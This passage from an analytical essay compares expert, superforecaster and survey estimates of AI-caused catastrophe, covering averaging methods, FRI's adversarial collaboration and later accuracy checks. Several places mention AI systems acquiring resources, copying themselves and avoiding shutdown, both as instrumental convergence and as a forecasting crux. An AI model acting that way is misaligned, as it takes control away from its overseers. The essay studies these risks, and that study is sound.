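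ESPAI's respondents had less practice with probabilities, so AI Impacts considers whether those who wrote 5% meant something far smaller. It thinks this unlikely. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they had also meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice such a mistake, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These arguments work well against rounding as an explanation, but less well against the worry that asking for a percentage makes people think of the risk as an everyday sort of chance. AI Impacts points out that, to its knowledge, that effect has been observed only once.

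### Earlier estimates in the question notes

The background material for the XPT's AI question included seven earlier estimates, among them Ord's and Carlsmith's. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' first median, 6%, was close to most of these, so the experts may have started from the estimates in the background material.

Participants' recollections give this some support. One, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others took Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the pessimists' position and did not want to look more extreme. If so, the list lowered some estimates. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that would lead to catastrophe, and put in their own numbers. He thought this method was biased towards answers of about 5%, because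 people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%.

The superforecasters saw the same list, and their final forecasts were less than a tenth of most estimates on it, so the list cannot have determined anyone's answer. They may have discounted it because many of the estimates came from people close to effective altruism.

The list weakens the case for treating agreement between sources as confirmation. If the XPT's AI experts gave 3% partly because they had read that other people said 5%, their answer adds less to those earlier estimates than an independent one would. ESPAI's 5% is more independent of Ord's estimate than the XPT's figure is, because ESPAI's median was already 5% in 2016, four years before *The Precipice*.

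### Medians, means and the spread of answers

Nearly all the figures people quote are medians, and using a different average can change them severalfold. For example, ESPAI's 2023 question about "future AI advances" had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the most worried respondent writes 20% or 99%, but the higher answer raises the mean.

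Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 17.6%. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is 6.5%. If the least worried person changes their answer from 1% to 0.0001%, the median stays at 5% and the mean barely moves, to 17.4%, but the geometric mean drops to about 1%. The geometric mean is therefore sensitive to answers very close to zero, which hardly affect the mean, while a few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median.

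The choice also affects how large the effect of selection appears to be:

| Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

The summit attendees' median estimate of AI risk was five times the researchers', and the Harvard audience's was about ten times as high. The means differ less, by factors of about two and three. A sizeable minority of ordinary AI researchers hold views like those of the safety leaders, which the median doesn't reflect.

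In the XPT the answers were even further apart. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 participants' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into yearly risks, using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/78), where *p* is the total risk and 78 is the number of years. Grilo left out the seven people who had answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. For the rest, the median was 0.0129% a year, or about 1% by 2100. The mean was nine times the median and about 22 times the geometric mean. This 22-fold gap is wider than the eightfold gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' median.

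Individual forecasts varied far more than the averages did. In Grilo's analysis, when converted back to totals for 2100, they range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. Much of this spread is within the groups. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near-certainty, while two were far lower, and their estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% measures only how precisely FRI estimated the middle of the group, and it can be mistaken for a consensus that did not exist.

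The best average depends on why the answers differ. The median is safer if the extreme answers are mostly careless, and some XPT answers were careless. One participant recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live. If each forecaster is about equally likely to be right, someone weighing the expected loss of life should use the mean. The mean barely changes if a sceptic answers one in a billion rather than one in a million, but a single sincere answer of 90% among a hundred people raises it by almost a percentage point.

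## Disagreement about AI itself, and the test of accuracy so far

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same question under the same rules, so wording and format can't explain the gap. Selection may have widened it, but only by bringing in people who already held different views about AI, and it doesn't explain why they held those views.

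### The beliefs behind the numbers

Experts gave about a 25% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. People who take that prospect seriously probably expect AI to replace most human work quickly, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. Skeptics are more likely to expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did.

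In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up project to find the other beliefs behind the disagreement, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 people "concerned" about AI. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take much longer to far surpass people at everything relevant. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

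The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. One argument for concern is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different aims will adopt similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any aim. The sceptics were typically not persuaded by such theoretical arguments and wanted to see real systems behave that way. They also had more faith in society's response to danger and thought that killing every person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

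### Eight weeks of argument

FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited the sceptics from XPT participants who had put AI extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom FRI expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

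The format addressed several complaints about the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read essays on AI risk beforehand, and most attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a large surviving population would not count. One commenter on FRI's summary, whose other estimates were close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth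 as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
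| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Answers to the question about 60% of humanity show how much the difficulty of killing everyone matters. An AI could meet that threshold without killing survivors in remote places, and the sceptics' median was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the groups therefore drops from 167 to 32. But the difference grows from 20 to 31 percentage points, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

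Eight weeks of discussion changed little. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to policymakers' reaction to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. FRI took the result as moderate evidence that poor engagement and misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The evidence is stronger for the sceptics, who put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group.

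FRI also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Together with the participants, it collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. It rated the promising ones by how far the answer would move a forecast on average, taking into account how likely each answer was. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development, after which she would say 6.2%. Without it she would say 29.7%. Her present forecast is the weighted average of the two:

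0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She most likely faces a rise of less than five points, and only occasionally a large fall.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a finding. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would settle the matter, because they would already disagree less if one existed.

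The two sides also expected different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes mostly involved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which turned interviews with 24 people into 75 forecasting questions, found a similar pattern. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harms most informative, whereas experts also valued questions about alignment. This is weak support, because only eight superforecasters rated the questions and the experts were all highly concerned about AI. But if the pattern is real, a breakthrough in alignment research could reassure the experts without changing the superforecasters' views.

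FRI found better evidence that the groups had different long-term expectations. Their estimates of the chance of a broad set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years were close, at 30% and 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Because FRI changed both the period and the outcomes, it is unclear which did more to narrow the gap. The groups' forecasts of when AI will displace humans differed by 405 years, which suggests that the period mattered a great deal. The sceptics accepted that AI would probably become very powerful, but they expected the risk to be spread over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

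FRI also found support for its remaining hypothesis, that the groups have different worldviews, although the evidence comes mostly from what participants wrote and said. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the loss of large mammals on most continents. Both groups appealed to history, but history doesn't show which comparison suits AI better. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps.

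Social ties may also contribute to the disagreement. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks the likelier reason is that a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising news, but people may also just follow their friends.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

A rival explanation is that many sceptics have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. People who knew the concept better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods of supervising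 AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Familiarity was only weakly linked to concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than the other participants, so this small group may have produced part of the correlation.

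Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and measured their views before and after reading. The texts had no clear effect, but 87 people are too few to detect a small effect, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for real familiarity. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

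Unfamiliarity with the arguments may therefore explain some of the spread in AI researchers' estimates, but it does little to explain why the superforecasters' estimates were low. The sceptics in FRI's project spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and could restate them well, yet they barely changed their estimates.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the XPT's question about AI catastrophe again, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, to a new group in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents to the May and June 2026 survey answered once for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical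 tasks. FRI later published the experts' median forecasts that assumed no scenario in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022, no scenario | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

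Averaging the 2% and the 10%, or comparing either with the XPT's 12%, would be a mistake. A forecaster's overall probability is the average of their answers for every possible scenario, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The slow and rapid scenarios leave out everything in between, and people disagree about how likely each one is.

Medians add a further problem, even when there are only two scenarios:

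| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 5% | 40% | 36.5% |

In this invented example, the median answers are a 50% chance of rapid progress, a 2% risk if progress is slow and a 10% risk if it is rapid. Combining these medians gives an overall risk of 6%, but the median estimate of overall risk is 3%, and no one in the group estimated 6%.

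LEAP's 5% is therefore the figure most comparable to the XPT's 12%. The two groups were made up differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. LEAP draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, while the XPT's small group of volunteers included many people with ties to effective altruism.

The experts' risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the other one. That ratio is nearly as large as the one between the XPT experts' and superforecasters' estimates for the same outcome. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

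Superforecasters have since come to expect AI to progress about as quickly as experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also gave a slightly higher chance than experts, 70% against 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters' figure is still much lower, different expectations about the pace of progress can't be the main reason.

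FRI now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median forecast of 12.3% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. That July, the best models had matched superforecasters on FRI's test of short-run forecasting. But the models were presumably trained on text that includes many of the human estimates, so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on them.

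### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
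| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were further off. They expected an AI to reach Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The experts' advantage was smaller than it looks, because their forecast of 8.6% was also poor for something that happened. Under the Brier score, where 1 is the worst score, the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84.

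Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Experts were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change.

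More recent evidence also suggests that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

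These misses are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 view of how fast AI would improve. They are much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would have dangerous goals, or whether people could stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who were more accurate on short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

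That result weakens the argument for lower estimates based on the Forecasting Research Institute's reciprocal scores, which showed that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk figures. If skill at predicting others' forecasts reflected good judgement in general, accuracy about real events should also have been associated with lower estimates, but so far it has not been. Both findings fit the objection that superforecasters simply know one another's views, although the test of accuracy is rough because it covers 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI.

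The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.
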